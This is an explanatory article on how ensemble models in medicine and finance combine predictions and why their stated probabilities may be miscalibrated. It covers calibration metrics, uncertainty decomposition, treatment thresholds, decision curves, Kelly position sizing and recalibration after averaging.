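# Why uncertainty estimates matter when combined models are used in medicine and finance

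## Ensembles, calibration and kinds of uncertainty

An ensemble uses a fixed rule to combine the predictions of several models, called members, into a single output. Medical researchers build ensembles to estimate, for example, the chance that a tumor is malignant or that a patient will die in intensive care. Banks and fund managers build them to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, or next month's return on a share. The combined prediction is usually more accurate than a typical member's. But people act on its size as well as its direction. A doctor treats once the risk is high enough, and an investor takes a larger position when the forecast looks more certain. An ensemble that estimates a risk at 2% when the true figure is 10% can therefore do harm even if it classifies most patients correctly.

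### Building and combining the members

Many ensembles consist of decision trees. A tree sorts cases by a series of questions (is the patient over 70? is the blood pressure below 100?) and assigns a prediction to each final group. A small change in the training data can produce a quite different tree. Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, makes use of this instability. It draws many random samples from the training data with replacement, trains one tree on each, and averages the trees' outputs or counts their votes. Each sample repeats some cases and omits others, so it holds only about 63% of the distinct cases and the trees differ. A random forest, as *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) explains, adds variety by considering only a random subset of the variables at every split.

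Boosting trains trees in sequence, each one to correct the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds up the corrections to make the final prediction. Both designs are common in medicine. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of models for surgical patients, counted random forests in 115 studies and XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, in 64. Each tree in a random forest makes a complete prediction, so the spread between trees gives some indication of how uncertain the answer is. The spread between trees in a boosted model doesn't, because each tree supplies only a correction. Measuring disagreement with boosting requires training several boosted models and comparing their predictions.

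An ensemble of neural networks needs no resampling, because each network starts training from random numbers and receives its data in random order. Repeating the same training procedure five times therefore gives five somewhat different networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, showed that averaging such networks gives uncertainty estimates at least as good as those of more complicated methods that approximate a probability distribution over a network's weights. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call these "deep ensembles" the de facto gold standard, but add that their lead narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

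An ensemble can also combine different kinds of models, such as a random forest, a regression and a neural network. In stacking, another model learns from data how to weight their outputs. A panel of large language models that all answer the same question is also an ensemble. *Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles* (2025) applies this idea to writing computer programs.

The most common rules for combining outputs are majority voting and averaging, and they can give opposite answers. Suppose three members put the probability of disease at 51%, 51% and 10%. Majority voting predicts disease because two of the three are above 50%, but the average is 37%, which predicts no disease. Averaging, which statisticians call the linear pool, takes into account how far each member's probability is from 50%, which voting ignores. But it also pulls the combined probability toward the middle of the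 members' range, which can make the stated confidence more or less accurate depending on how the members erred.

### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

Accuracy is the share of cases the model gets right. If the model outputs a probability, someone has to choose a cutoff first, often 50%. Accuracy is a poor guide for rare conditions. If 4% of people have a disease, a model that labels everybody healthy is 96% accurate.

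Ranking quality can be measured without choosing a cutoff. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among cases to which a calibrated model gives a 10% probability, one in ten turns out positive. AUROC cannot detect miscalibration because it depends only on the order of the probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would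 make a woman at extreme risk appear safe but leave the AUROC unchanged. The actual model is also miscalibrated, though less severely. In 894 women examined between 2015 and 2019, it reached an AUROC of 0.91, but 434 of them had cancer, 23% more than the sum of its predicted probabilities.

Ordinary training choices can cause much larger gaps. When a disease is rare, developers often duplicate the sick patients in the training data until half the cases are positive. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested this and two similar techniques on ten clinical data sets. For undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of the participants had, boosted trees kept an AUROC of 0.83 after the duplication, but their Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, rose from 0.027 to 0.162. A model that gave everyone the base rate would have scored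 about 0.04 or less. The boosted trees overestimated risk because half the cases in their training data were positive.

Two formulas make calibration measurable. For the expected calibration error, or ECE, one sorts the cases into groups (bins) with similar stated probabilities and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|p_k - q_k|$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of cases in bin $k$, $N$ the total, $p_k$ the average stated probability in the bin and $q_k$ the observed frequency. The Brier score needs no bins:

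$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened in case $i$ and 0 if not. The table applies both to 100 invented patients and three invented models. Model C gives every patient the overall rate of 22%.

| | Patients | Turned out ill | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk group | 60 | 6 (10%) | 10% | 2% | 22% |
| Middle group | 30 | 9 (30%) | 30% | 30% | 22% |
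| High-risk group | 10 | 7 (70%) | 70% | 95% | 22% |
| Accuracy at a 50% cutoff | | | 82% | 82% | 78% |
| AUROC | | | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| ECE | | | 0 | 0.073 | 0 |
| Brier score | | | 0.138 | 0.148 | 0.172 |

Models A and B have identical accuracy and ranking and differ only in the last two rows. Model B is overconfident because its probabilities are too low at the low end and too high at the high end. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.073. Model C has a perfect ECE but is useless because it does not distinguish between patients.

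The Brier score penalizes both faults because, as a short derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows, it equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the squared version of the calibration gap. Resolution measures how far the groups' observed frequencies spread around the overall rate, so a model scores better when it separates high risks from low ones. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. The score is 0 − 0.034 + 0.172 for Model A, 0.010 − 0.034 + 0.172 for Model B, and 0.172 for Model C, whose reliability and resolution terms are both zero. Because of the uncertainty term, Brier scores from populations with different disease rates are not comparable.

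Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. Nine example predictions in Pavlovic's *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) give an ECE of 0.104 with five bins and 0.176 with ten. The ten-bin figure rises to 0.236 if a single prediction of exactly 70%, which sits on a bin edge, is moved to the neighbouring bin. Nine cases is an extreme example, but this sensitivity is a reason to be wary of small differences in ECE between two models. The definition of ECE also varies. Machine-learning papers usually compute it from the model's confidence in its top answer, while clinical papers tend to use the probability of the event. A 2% risk of cancer would therefore count as 98% confidence in "no cancer" under the first definition and as 2% under the second.

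A reliability diagram, or calibration plot, shows details of a model's calibration that a single summary number leaves out. It plots observed frequency (vertical axis) against stated probability (horizontal axis), and a perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. The model underestimates risk where points fall above the diagonal and overestimates it where they fall below. Model B has a point above the diagonal at low probabilities and one below it at high probabilities, which is the typical pattern of overconfidence.

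Even a perfect calibration diagram describes only the average over everyone in it. *Same Hospital, Different Outcome*, a study of stroke patients in northern Israel, fitted a model of death in hospital to 487 patients without regard to population group. The model predicted 41 deaths, and 41 occurred. Among Jewish patients it predicted 25.4 deaths and 31 occurred, while among Arab patients it predicted 15.6 and 10 occurred. The numbers are small and both groups' confidence intervals include perfect calibration, so the study illustrates how errors can cancel but is weak evidence of a bias. Still, predictions for a small group can be badly wrong with little effect on the total. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) constructs a model that is calibrated overall but leads to harmful decisions among both men and women. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*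 (2025) describes a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of a large collection of subgroups.

Calibration is also hard to check once a model is in use. If doctors treat the patients a model flags and the treatment works, fewer of them fall ill than predicted, so a sound model appears to overestimate risk. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) therefore defines calibration by the outcome patients would have had without treatment, which nobody can observe directly for treated patients.

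### Noise in the case and gaps in the model

A calibrated probability of 50% can mean that the case is a toss-up on the available information or that the model has learned too little about cases of this type. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the case itself, so more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better data could reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025) traces noise in medical data to sources such as reconstruction artifacts in MRI scans, low contrast in X-rays and missing entries in health records.

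Distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is useful because the remedies differ. A tutorial by Creatis-Myriad, a medical-imaging group, advises a clinician who faces high aleatoric uncertainty to order another test that might resolve the ambiguity. When epistemic uncertainty is high, the clinician should distrust the prediction and the developers should collect more cases like this one. However, the split depends on the model's inputs. If a hospital adds a blood test, the model can learn some of what used to be noise. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore call the split a modeling convention.

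Ensembles offer a standard way to estimate the two parts. It relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability is. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit at 50%. Write $\bar p$ for the average of the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$ that the $M$ members give. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{disagreement}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

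so that disagreement, which the literature calls mutual information, is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the members' average entropy.

If two members of an ensemble both give a probability of 50%, the average is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so their disagreement, which is the total entropy minus the members' average entropy, is 0. If the members instead give 90% and 10%, the average and total entropy are the same, but each member's entropy is only 0.47 bits, which leaves a disagreement of about 0.53 bits. A doctor who saw only the average could not tell a patient whose outcome both members rate as uncertain on the available information from one for whom they make fairly confident but opposite predictions.

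Mutual information has defects that matter in practice. It depends on where the members' probabilities lie as well as how far apart they are. Two members that give 60% and 40% have a disagreement of 0.03 bits, while two that give 99% and 79% have a disagreement of 0.09 bits, though the gap is twenty points in both cases. The variance of the probabilities is 0.01 for both pairs, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) favors a variance-based split partly for this reason. It also cites evidence that the usual estimates of mutual information perform close to chance when the cases themselves are ambiguous, as many are in medicine.

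A deeper objection is that disagreement reflects only the differences among the models that were trained. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, point out that total uncertainty is low when all members extrapolate confidently to the same wrong answer. They also prove that disagreement among $M$ members can add at most $\log M$ to the total, however strange the input. In their experiment, five networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles did not disagree systematically more on images of house numbers, which none of them had seen in training, than on the familiar pictures. Although high disagreement is a reason for caution, low disagreement is weak evidence that a prediction is safe.

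### Prediction intervals and referral

For a numerical quantity such as a share's return, the ensemble can give a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value a stated percentage of the time. Each member gives a mean and a variance. The aleatoric part of the uncertainty is the average of the variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of the means. If one member forecasts a monthly return of 4%, another forecasts 0%, and both attach a standard deviation of 3 points, the aleatoric part is 9 and the epistemic part is 4. The total of 13 corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.6, so under a normal approximation the 95% interval runs from about −5% to +9%. An investor who ignored the disagreement between the two members would use a range about a sixth too narrow.

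Interval coverage tests such ranges. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. Conformal prediction methods can guarantee this for almost any model by using errors on a separate set of cases to set the interval's width. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the guarantee fails under distribution shift, when new cases differ in kind from the earlier ones, and that it holds only on average. For example, if intervals cover 97% of 900 ordinary patients and 77% of 100 unusual ones, overall coverage is still 95%.

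Another use of uncertainty is referral, also called selective prediction, in which the system answers the cases it is surest of and passes the rest to a person. Researchers evaluate it by ranking the cases by confidence and plotting the error rate on the answered cases against the share answered. Model A in the table errs on 18% of patients if it answers for everyone. If it answers only for the 60 in the low-risk group, it errs on 10% of them. Model C has the same confidence in every case, so referral leaves its expected error at 22% whatever share it answers.

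The curve, like AUROC, depends only on the order of a model's predictions. Overconfident Model B has the same error rate as Model A whatever share of patients they answer for. Recalibrating it would therefore gain nothing for a hospital that always refers the least certain 40% of patients, but it would help a hospital that refers patients whenever confidence is below 90%. Under that rule, Model A answers for 60 patients and errs on 10% of them, as its probabilities imply. Model B also answers for the ten high-risk patients, and it errs on 13% of its 70 patients, although its probabilities imply an error rate between 2% and 3%.

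## How a misstated probability changes a treatment or an investment

A wrong probability does harm when it changes someone's decision. A doctor making a yes-or-no choice can still choose correctly with a badly wrong risk estimate, but when an investor sizes a position by the forecast, any error in the forecast changes the size of the position.

### The treatment threshold

Suppose a doctor must either treat a patient now or leave the patient untreated, with no further test available. Let $p$ be the probability that the patient is ill, $B$ the benefit of treating someone who is ill, and $C$ the harm of treating someone who is healthy. Compared with doing nothing, treatment has an expected gain of

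$$pB - (1-p)C$$

The doctor should treat when this is positive, which happens when $p$ exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{C}{C+B}$$

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer published this result in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the original derivation and the equivalent form $1/(1+B/C)$ for the threshold.

With $B=9$ and $C=1$, the threshold is 10%. Conversely, a doctor who treats patients whose risk is 10% or higher regards a missed illness as nine times as bad as a needless treatment. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer.

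Now suppose a model gives a risk of 4% to patients whose true risk is 15%. The doctor leaves them untreated and each loses 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.5 units, where one unit is the harm of a needless treatment. If the model gives 30% to patients whose true risk is 60%, the error is almost three times as large in percentage points and costs nothing, because both figures exceed 10%. In general, an error that carries the estimate across the threshold costs

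$$(B+C)\,|p - p^*|$$

where $p$ is the true risk, and any other error is free. The estimate itself doesn't appear in the formula. A patient with a true risk of 11% loses 0.1 units whether the model gives 9% or 1%. Mistakes close to the threshold are therefore easy to make but cheap. The expensive ones come from models that give a very low figure to someone in real danger: a patient with a 40% risk and a score of 5% loses 3 units.

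The threshold also depends on the treatment. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth taking when the risk of a heart attack is at least 10%, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. A drug that cuts the risk by a fifth is worth taking from 5%. Djulbegovic and colleagues also weight the side effect by how bad the patient considers it. Someone who considers it twice as bad as a heart attack would need a risk of 20% before taking the weaker drug, so an estimate of 4% instead of 15% would not change that person's decision.

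### Unknown costs and decision curves

One objection is that nobody knows $B$ and $C$. In *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a commentary on the 1975 paper, Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi observe that people struggle to measure how much they value an outcome and that doctors dislike bringing costs into treatment at all. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that few clinicians use the threshold model, because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from those doctors apply in practice.

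Vickers and colleagues reply that a probability can't guide a decision without some threshold. If nobody can tell whether a 40% risk of cancer is high or low, the model can't help anyone choose. But a range of thresholds is often enough, and it is much easier to agree on than a single number. For prostate biopsy, they consider it unreasonable to require a cancer risk above 20% before doing the procedure.

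Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), builds on this reply. At each threshold $t$ in the range, it measures a model's net benefit:

$$\text{NB}(t) = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

True positives are ill patients whose estimated risk reaches $t$, false positives are healthy patients whose estimated risk reaches $t$, and $n$ is the total number of patients. The factor $t/(1-t)$ equals $C/B$, so net benefit is the average gain per patient divided by $B$. A net benefit of 0.10 is as good as treating ten ill patients and no healthy ones in every hundred patients. The analyst plots net benefit against the threshold and compares the model with treating everyone and treating no one.

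The three invented models from the previous section show what the curve adds. Of their 100 patients, 22 turned out to be ill. Model A is calibrated, Model B ranks the patients in the same order but is overconfident, and Model C gives every patient a 22% probability of illness.

| Threshold | Model A | Model B | Model C | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.179 | 0.147 | 0.179 | 0.179 | 0 |
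| 20% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | −0.050 | 0 | −2.900 | 0 |

At a threshold of 20%, overconfidence does no harm because Models A and B select the same 40 patients. At 5%, a hospital would do better to treat everyone than to follow Model B, because 10% of the 60 patients the model leaves out are ill. At 80%, it would do better to treat no one, because only 70% of the ten patients Model B selects are ill. Hoessly (2026) proves the general rule in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*. A model beats treating no one exactly when the illness rate among the patients it selects is above the threshold, and it beats treating everyone exactly when the rate among the remaining patients is below it.

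Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, found the same pattern in simulations with 500,000 patients per setting, where every kind of miscalibration lowered net benefit. Models A and B can tie at 20% only because their patients fall into three groups. When risks vary continuously, some patients are always close enough to the threshold for an error to move them across it. At thresholds below the overall disease rate, overconfident models sometimes did worse than treating everyone, and at thresholds above it, they sometimes did worse than treating no one. Underconfident models, whose probabilities lay too close to the disease rate, lost benefit but never did worse than either policy. So if the average predicted risk is right, an underconfident model is still at least as good as no model, but an overconfident one can leave patients worse off.

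*Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of two prostate cancer models. The Sunnybrook model ranked patients better than the other, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.61. But it underestimated risk, and at some risk thresholds below the 41% cancer rate, using it to decide whom to biopsy did worse than biopsying every man.

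Van Calster and Vickers also built a model for men who had finished chemotherapy for testicular cancer. It estimated the chance that the remaining lymph nodes held only benign tissue, in which case surgery brings no benefit. They fitted it to 150 Norwegian patients and tested it on 315 in Indiana, where it was overconfident. Skipping surgery whenever the estimate reached a threshold between 65% and 90% would have left the patients worse off than operating on all of them. Recalibration removed the harm, but the researchers recalibrated and checked the model on the same patients, which makes the result look better than it should.

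A model can outperform both policies and still not be calibrated well enough. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, by Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, describes a miscalibrated model that did so and would have gained substantially from recalibration.

Decision curves only partly answer the objection about unknown costs. If one model has the highest net benefit over the whole reasonable range of thresholds, nobody needs to settle the exact costs. If the curves cross within that range, Vickers and colleagues would normally call the model's benefit unproven. They also warn against the common misuse of picking the threshold where a model does best and recommending that patients adopt it. Researchers have to set the range first, based on the harms, and Hoessly calls net benefit arbitrary when they don't.

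### The size of an investment

An investor chooses an amount as well as a direction. Let $f$ be the share of the investor's wealth in a risky asset, $\mu$ the asset's expected yearly return above the interest rate, and $\sigma$ its volatility, the standard deviation of that return. If the investor can borrow at the interest rate and adjusts the position continually, wealth grows in the long run, over and above interest, at the rate

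$$g = f\mu - \frac{f^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

The second term is the growth lost to volatility. An account that gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next ends at 75% of its starting value, although its average return is zero. Growth is highest where the derivative $\mu - f\sigma^2$ is zero, at $f = \mu/\sigma^2$, which is known as the Kelly criterion.

If $\mu=4\%$ and $\sigma=20\%$, the best position is $f=1$, which means investing all of the investor's wealth without borrowing, and growth is 2% a year. The table shows what happens if a model gets the expected return right but misstates the volatility.

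| Stated volatility | Position $f$ | Growth the investor expects | Growth the investor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.00 | 8.0% | −16.0% |
| 15% | 1.78 | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 1.00 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

An investor who believes the 10% volatility estimate borrows three times their own wealth and loses 16% a year on a sound asset. Estimating volatility at half its true value lowers annual growth by 18 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for estimating it at twice its true value. Growth falls to zero when the investor takes twice the best position, which happens if the model puts volatility at about 14%, or if it gets volatility right but doubles the expected return.

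In theory every misstated volatility changes the investor's position, whereas an error on a 60% risk can leave the treatment unchanged. But growth changes little near the best position, and a stated volatility of 19% still yields 1.98%. A fund that may not borrow cannot hold more than $f=1$, so it takes the same position whether its model gives a volatility of 20% or 10%, and it loses nothing by the error.

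Ignoring disagreement between an ensemble's members is one way to understate volatility. In the earlier example of two members that forecast monthly returns of 4% and 0%, the total variance was 13, of which 4 came from disagreement. If 13 is correct, an investor who used only the remaining 9 would take a position 44% too large and lose about a fifth of the attainable growth. When members disagree, some portfolio rules shrink a position by more than the total variance requires.

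### When ranking or the average is enough

A better uncertainty estimate doesn't always improve a decision. If a clinic gives its 20 places to the 20 patients with the highest scores, only the ranking matters. The same is true for a hospital that always refers a fixed share of its patients, or a fund that buys equal amounts of the 50 shares with the highest forecasts. Calibration does matter if the errors differ between groups, because patients whose scores are twice as high as they should be will take places from others who need them more. It also matters to whoever decides whether 20 places are enough.

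When a doctor must either treat or not treat, the choice depends on the average of the ensemble members' probabilities, not on how much the members disagree. The expected gain from treatment, $pB-(1-p)C$, is linear in $p$, so its average over the members equals the gain at their average probability. For example, suppose the threshold is still 10% and all members of an ensemble put Anna's risk at 8%. For David, half of them give 1% and the other half 15%, so his average is also 8%. If the members are equally credible, treatment has an expected gain of −0.2 units for both patients, and the doctor should treat neither.

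A treatment decision can depend on how the probability behind it is calculated. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe a man who wants a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is 5% or more. The fitted equation puts his risk at 5.1%, so he would have the biopsy. When they refitted the model on many resampled versions of the data and averaged the results, his risk fell to 4.7%, below his threshold. They use the case to argue that developers should account for uncertainty even when they report a single number. The stakes in this case are small, however, because at a 5% threshold the expected net harm of a biopsy for a man with a 4.7% risk is only 6% of the harm of one needless biopsy.

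### Testing and referral

Disagreement between the members starts to matter once the doctor can test, wait or refer the patient. Suppose a test could show which half of the members is right about David. There is a one-half chance that his risk is 15%, in which case treatment gains 0.5 units. Otherwise his risk is 1% and he goes untreated. The test is therefore worth 0.25 units to him, and the doctor should order it if its harm and expense total less than that. It's worth nothing to Anna, because the members already agree about her. It would also be worth nothing to David if his members were split between 1% and 9%, since neither result would lead to treatment.

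The value of a test depends on what it reveals. A perfect test for the disease would find the 8% who are ill and gain an average of 0.08 × 9 = 0.72 units for both Anna and David. That gain depends on the average probability, whereas disagreement between the models shows the value of learning which one to trust.

A wide range of estimates is therefore a reason to gather more information only if it straddles the threshold. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* makes this point about statins, which doctors commonly prescribe when the risk of cardiovascular disease is at least 10%. An interval from 30% to 95% may be acceptable because every value in it calls for the drug, while the much narrower interval from 5% to 30% may not be. In an example from Riley and colleagues, the decision also depends on the patient. A model puts a man's risk of prostate cancer at 0.5%, with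 an interval from 0.1% to 10%. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might reasonably decline a biopsy, whereas a healthy man of 40 might want more information because his risk could be as high as 10%.

The option to test changes which errors do harm. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, replaced the single threshold with two. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test only in between, where the test is worth its risks. If $B=9$ and $C=1$ as before, and a test detects 90% of the ill, clears 90% of the healthy and does 0.2 units of harm, the doctor should test at risks between about 3.7% and 39%.

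These numbers reverse which of the two errors from the beginning of the section does harm. The patient with a 15% risk and a score of 4% now gets the test, which is also the best choice for a true risk of 15%, so the error is harmless. The patient with a 60% risk and a score of 30% also gets the test, but immediate treatment would have been better, and the patient loses 0.38 units. The model alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a given miscalibration matters.

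Referral works in a similar way. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a system that may decline to answer. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and a referral a loss of $c$. If the probability of illness is $p$, the system's expected loss is $1-p$ if it answers "ill" and $p$ if it answers "healthy". It should refer when both exceed $c$, that is, when $p$ lies between $c$ and $1-c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this rule needs little precision. If $c$ is 0.2, the system answers "ill" whenever the probability is above 80%, so it gives the same answer at 88% and 96%.

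When a missed illness does more harm than an unnecessary treatment, the range of probabilities that justifies a referral shifts. Suppose a specialist always finds the right answer and a referral does 0.5 units of harm. If a patient's probability of illness is $p$, the expected harm is $9p$ without treatment and $1-p$ with it, so referral does the least harm when $p$ is between 5.6% and 50%. Model A gives its 60 low-risk patients a 10% probability, so all of them are referred, for a total of 30 units of harm. Overconfident Model B gives them 2%, so they are sent home untreated. Six are ill, which results in 54 units of harm.

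Fumera, Roli and Giacinto show in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that exact probabilities are impossible to obtain in practice. The three researchers propose a separate threshold for each class. A hospital could instead recalibrate the model and keep the rule.

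The rule also assumes that every referral has the same cost and benefit. It uses only the average probability, so it doesn't distinguish Anna from David. A specialist who can add nothing to the models' predictions for Anna can't improve the decision about her, while one who can tell which half of the members is right about David gains him 0.25 units. A hospital with room for one more referral should therefore refer David. The advantage of referring him depends on what the specialist knows and on how clinicians respond to the cases they receive.

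## Why combined models misstate their confidence

Every rule for combining probabilities suits one degree of overlap in the models' information. Averaging is right when all the models have the same evidence, but it understates confidence when each has evidence that the others lack. Multiplying the odds is right when the models have separate evidence, but it overstates confidence when they share it. Models can also agree because they all lack the same information, or because the world has changed in a way that doesn't show in their inputs, so disagreement between them, which people often use as a warning, can miss these problems.

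### Averaging calibrated members

Suppose half the patients at a clinic have a disease. One member of an ensemble uses a blood test and another uses a scan. Each is right for 80% of patients, and gives an 80% probability of illness when its evidence points to illness and 20% when it doesn't. The two kinds of evidence are independent given the diagnosis, so a misleading blood test doesn't make a misleading scan more likely. When both members give 80%, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of illness by four. The odds rise from 1:1 to 16:1, a probability of 94%, but averaging the two members' probabilities still gives 80%.

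| Members' probabilities | Share of patients | Actually ill | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 34% | 94% | 80% |
| 80% and 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% and 20% | 34% | 6% | 20% |

Both members are perfectly calibrated, yet their average has an ECE of 0.096. Its confidence is right where the members disagree and too low where they agree. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved more generally that a weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is never calibrated if at least two of them have nonzero weight.

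The size of the error depends on how much the members differ. If a model's probabilities are right, its expected Brier score on a case with probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, subtract this expected score from the actual one:

$$D = \text{Brier} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

A calibrated model has $D=0$. Overconfidence makes $D$ positive and underconfidence makes it negative. Let $V$ be the variance of the members' probabilities on a case, averaged over all cases. Averaging the members improves the actual Brier score by $V$ compared with their mean score, and it raises the expected score by $V$. Therefore

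$$D_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m D_m - 2V$$

In the clinic, $V$ is 0.32 × 0.09 = 0.029. Each member has an actual and an expected Brier score of 0.160, where lower is better. Because the members disagree, averaging their predictions lowers the actual score by $V$, to 0.131, but raises the expected score, computed from the averaged probabilities, by $V$, to 0.189. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) extends this result to a family of scores that also covers forecasts of numerical quantities.

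Whether the underconfidence matters depends on the decision. With the 10% treatment threshold used earlier, patients given a 20% risk by both models should go untreated, because only 6% of them are ill. Their average prediction is also 20%, so they would all be treated, at an expected loss of 0.4 units each. This is no worse than treating everyone, in line with Van Calster and Vickers's simulations.

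Adding the variance of the members' forecasts to their average variance corrects an ensemble whose members leave out their own uncertainty about the forecast, but double-counts that uncertainty if they already include it. In the earlier example, two members forecast monthly returns of 4% and 0%, and adding their disagreement raised the variance from 9 to 13. This is right if each member's 9 covers only the noise in returns and leaves out what the member has failed to learn. Suppose instead that the members are calibrated, so their forecasts miss by a mean squared error of 9, and that they always differ by four points. The averaged forecast then has a mean squared error of 9 − 4 = 5, but the ensemble still reports 13. An investor who applies the Kelly formula to the reported variance takes 38% of the best position and gets about 62% of the attainable growth.

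Wu and Gales (2021) show in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that an ensemble of calibrated members must be underconfident if it is more accurate than its members are on average. The averaged probability of the ensemble's chosen answer can't exceed the average probability that the members give to their own preferred answers, which equals their average accuracy when they are calibrated. Greater accuracy is the usual reason for building an ensemble. They also prove that averaging preserves a weak kind of calibration. If each member's mean probability for every outcome matches how often that outcome occurs, the ensemble's does too. In that case, a hospital that adds up the averaged risks to plan its beds will get the right total.

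### Calibrating after combining

These results seem to contradict the good reputation of deep ensembles. Rahaman and Thiery explain the apparent contradiction with an experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They trained ordinary networks, which were overconfident, and recalibrated each one before averaging their predictions.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
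| Single networks | 70.8% | 0.098 | 0.411 |
| Average of the single networks | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each recalibrated | 70.8% | 0.021 | 0.396 |
| Average of the recalibrated networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.331 |
| Average first, then recalibrate | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.303 |

The overconfident networks had a positive $D$, and averaging subtracted $2V$ from it, bringing it closer to zero. The recalibrated networks started near zero, so the same subtraction left their average badly underconfident. Wu and Gales's ceiling makes this unavoidable, because members that are right about 71% of the time, with average confidence to match, can't produce an average confidence near 78%. Most early studies of deep ensembles tested only the situation in the first two rows, so averaging seemed to fix miscalibration when two opposite errors were partly cancelling.

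The cancellation can be too small or too large. If overconfident members make nearly the same predictions, $V$ is small and their average is still overconfident, as the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) points out. If the training method already makes members cautious, averaging makes calibration worse. Mixup, a popular technique that trains networks on blends of two images, tends to make them cautious. In Rahaman and Thiery's test with only 1,000 training images from the ten-category set CIFAR-10, single networks trained with mixup had an ECE of 0.070 and an average of 30 had 0.139. The average still had a better Brier score, 0.431 compared with 0.463, because averaging made the predictions more accurate.

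The remedy is to combine first and calibrate the result. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, raises each outcome's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature $\tau$ below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme. At the clinic, $\tau=0.5$ turns an average of 80% into

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.2^2} = 94\%$$

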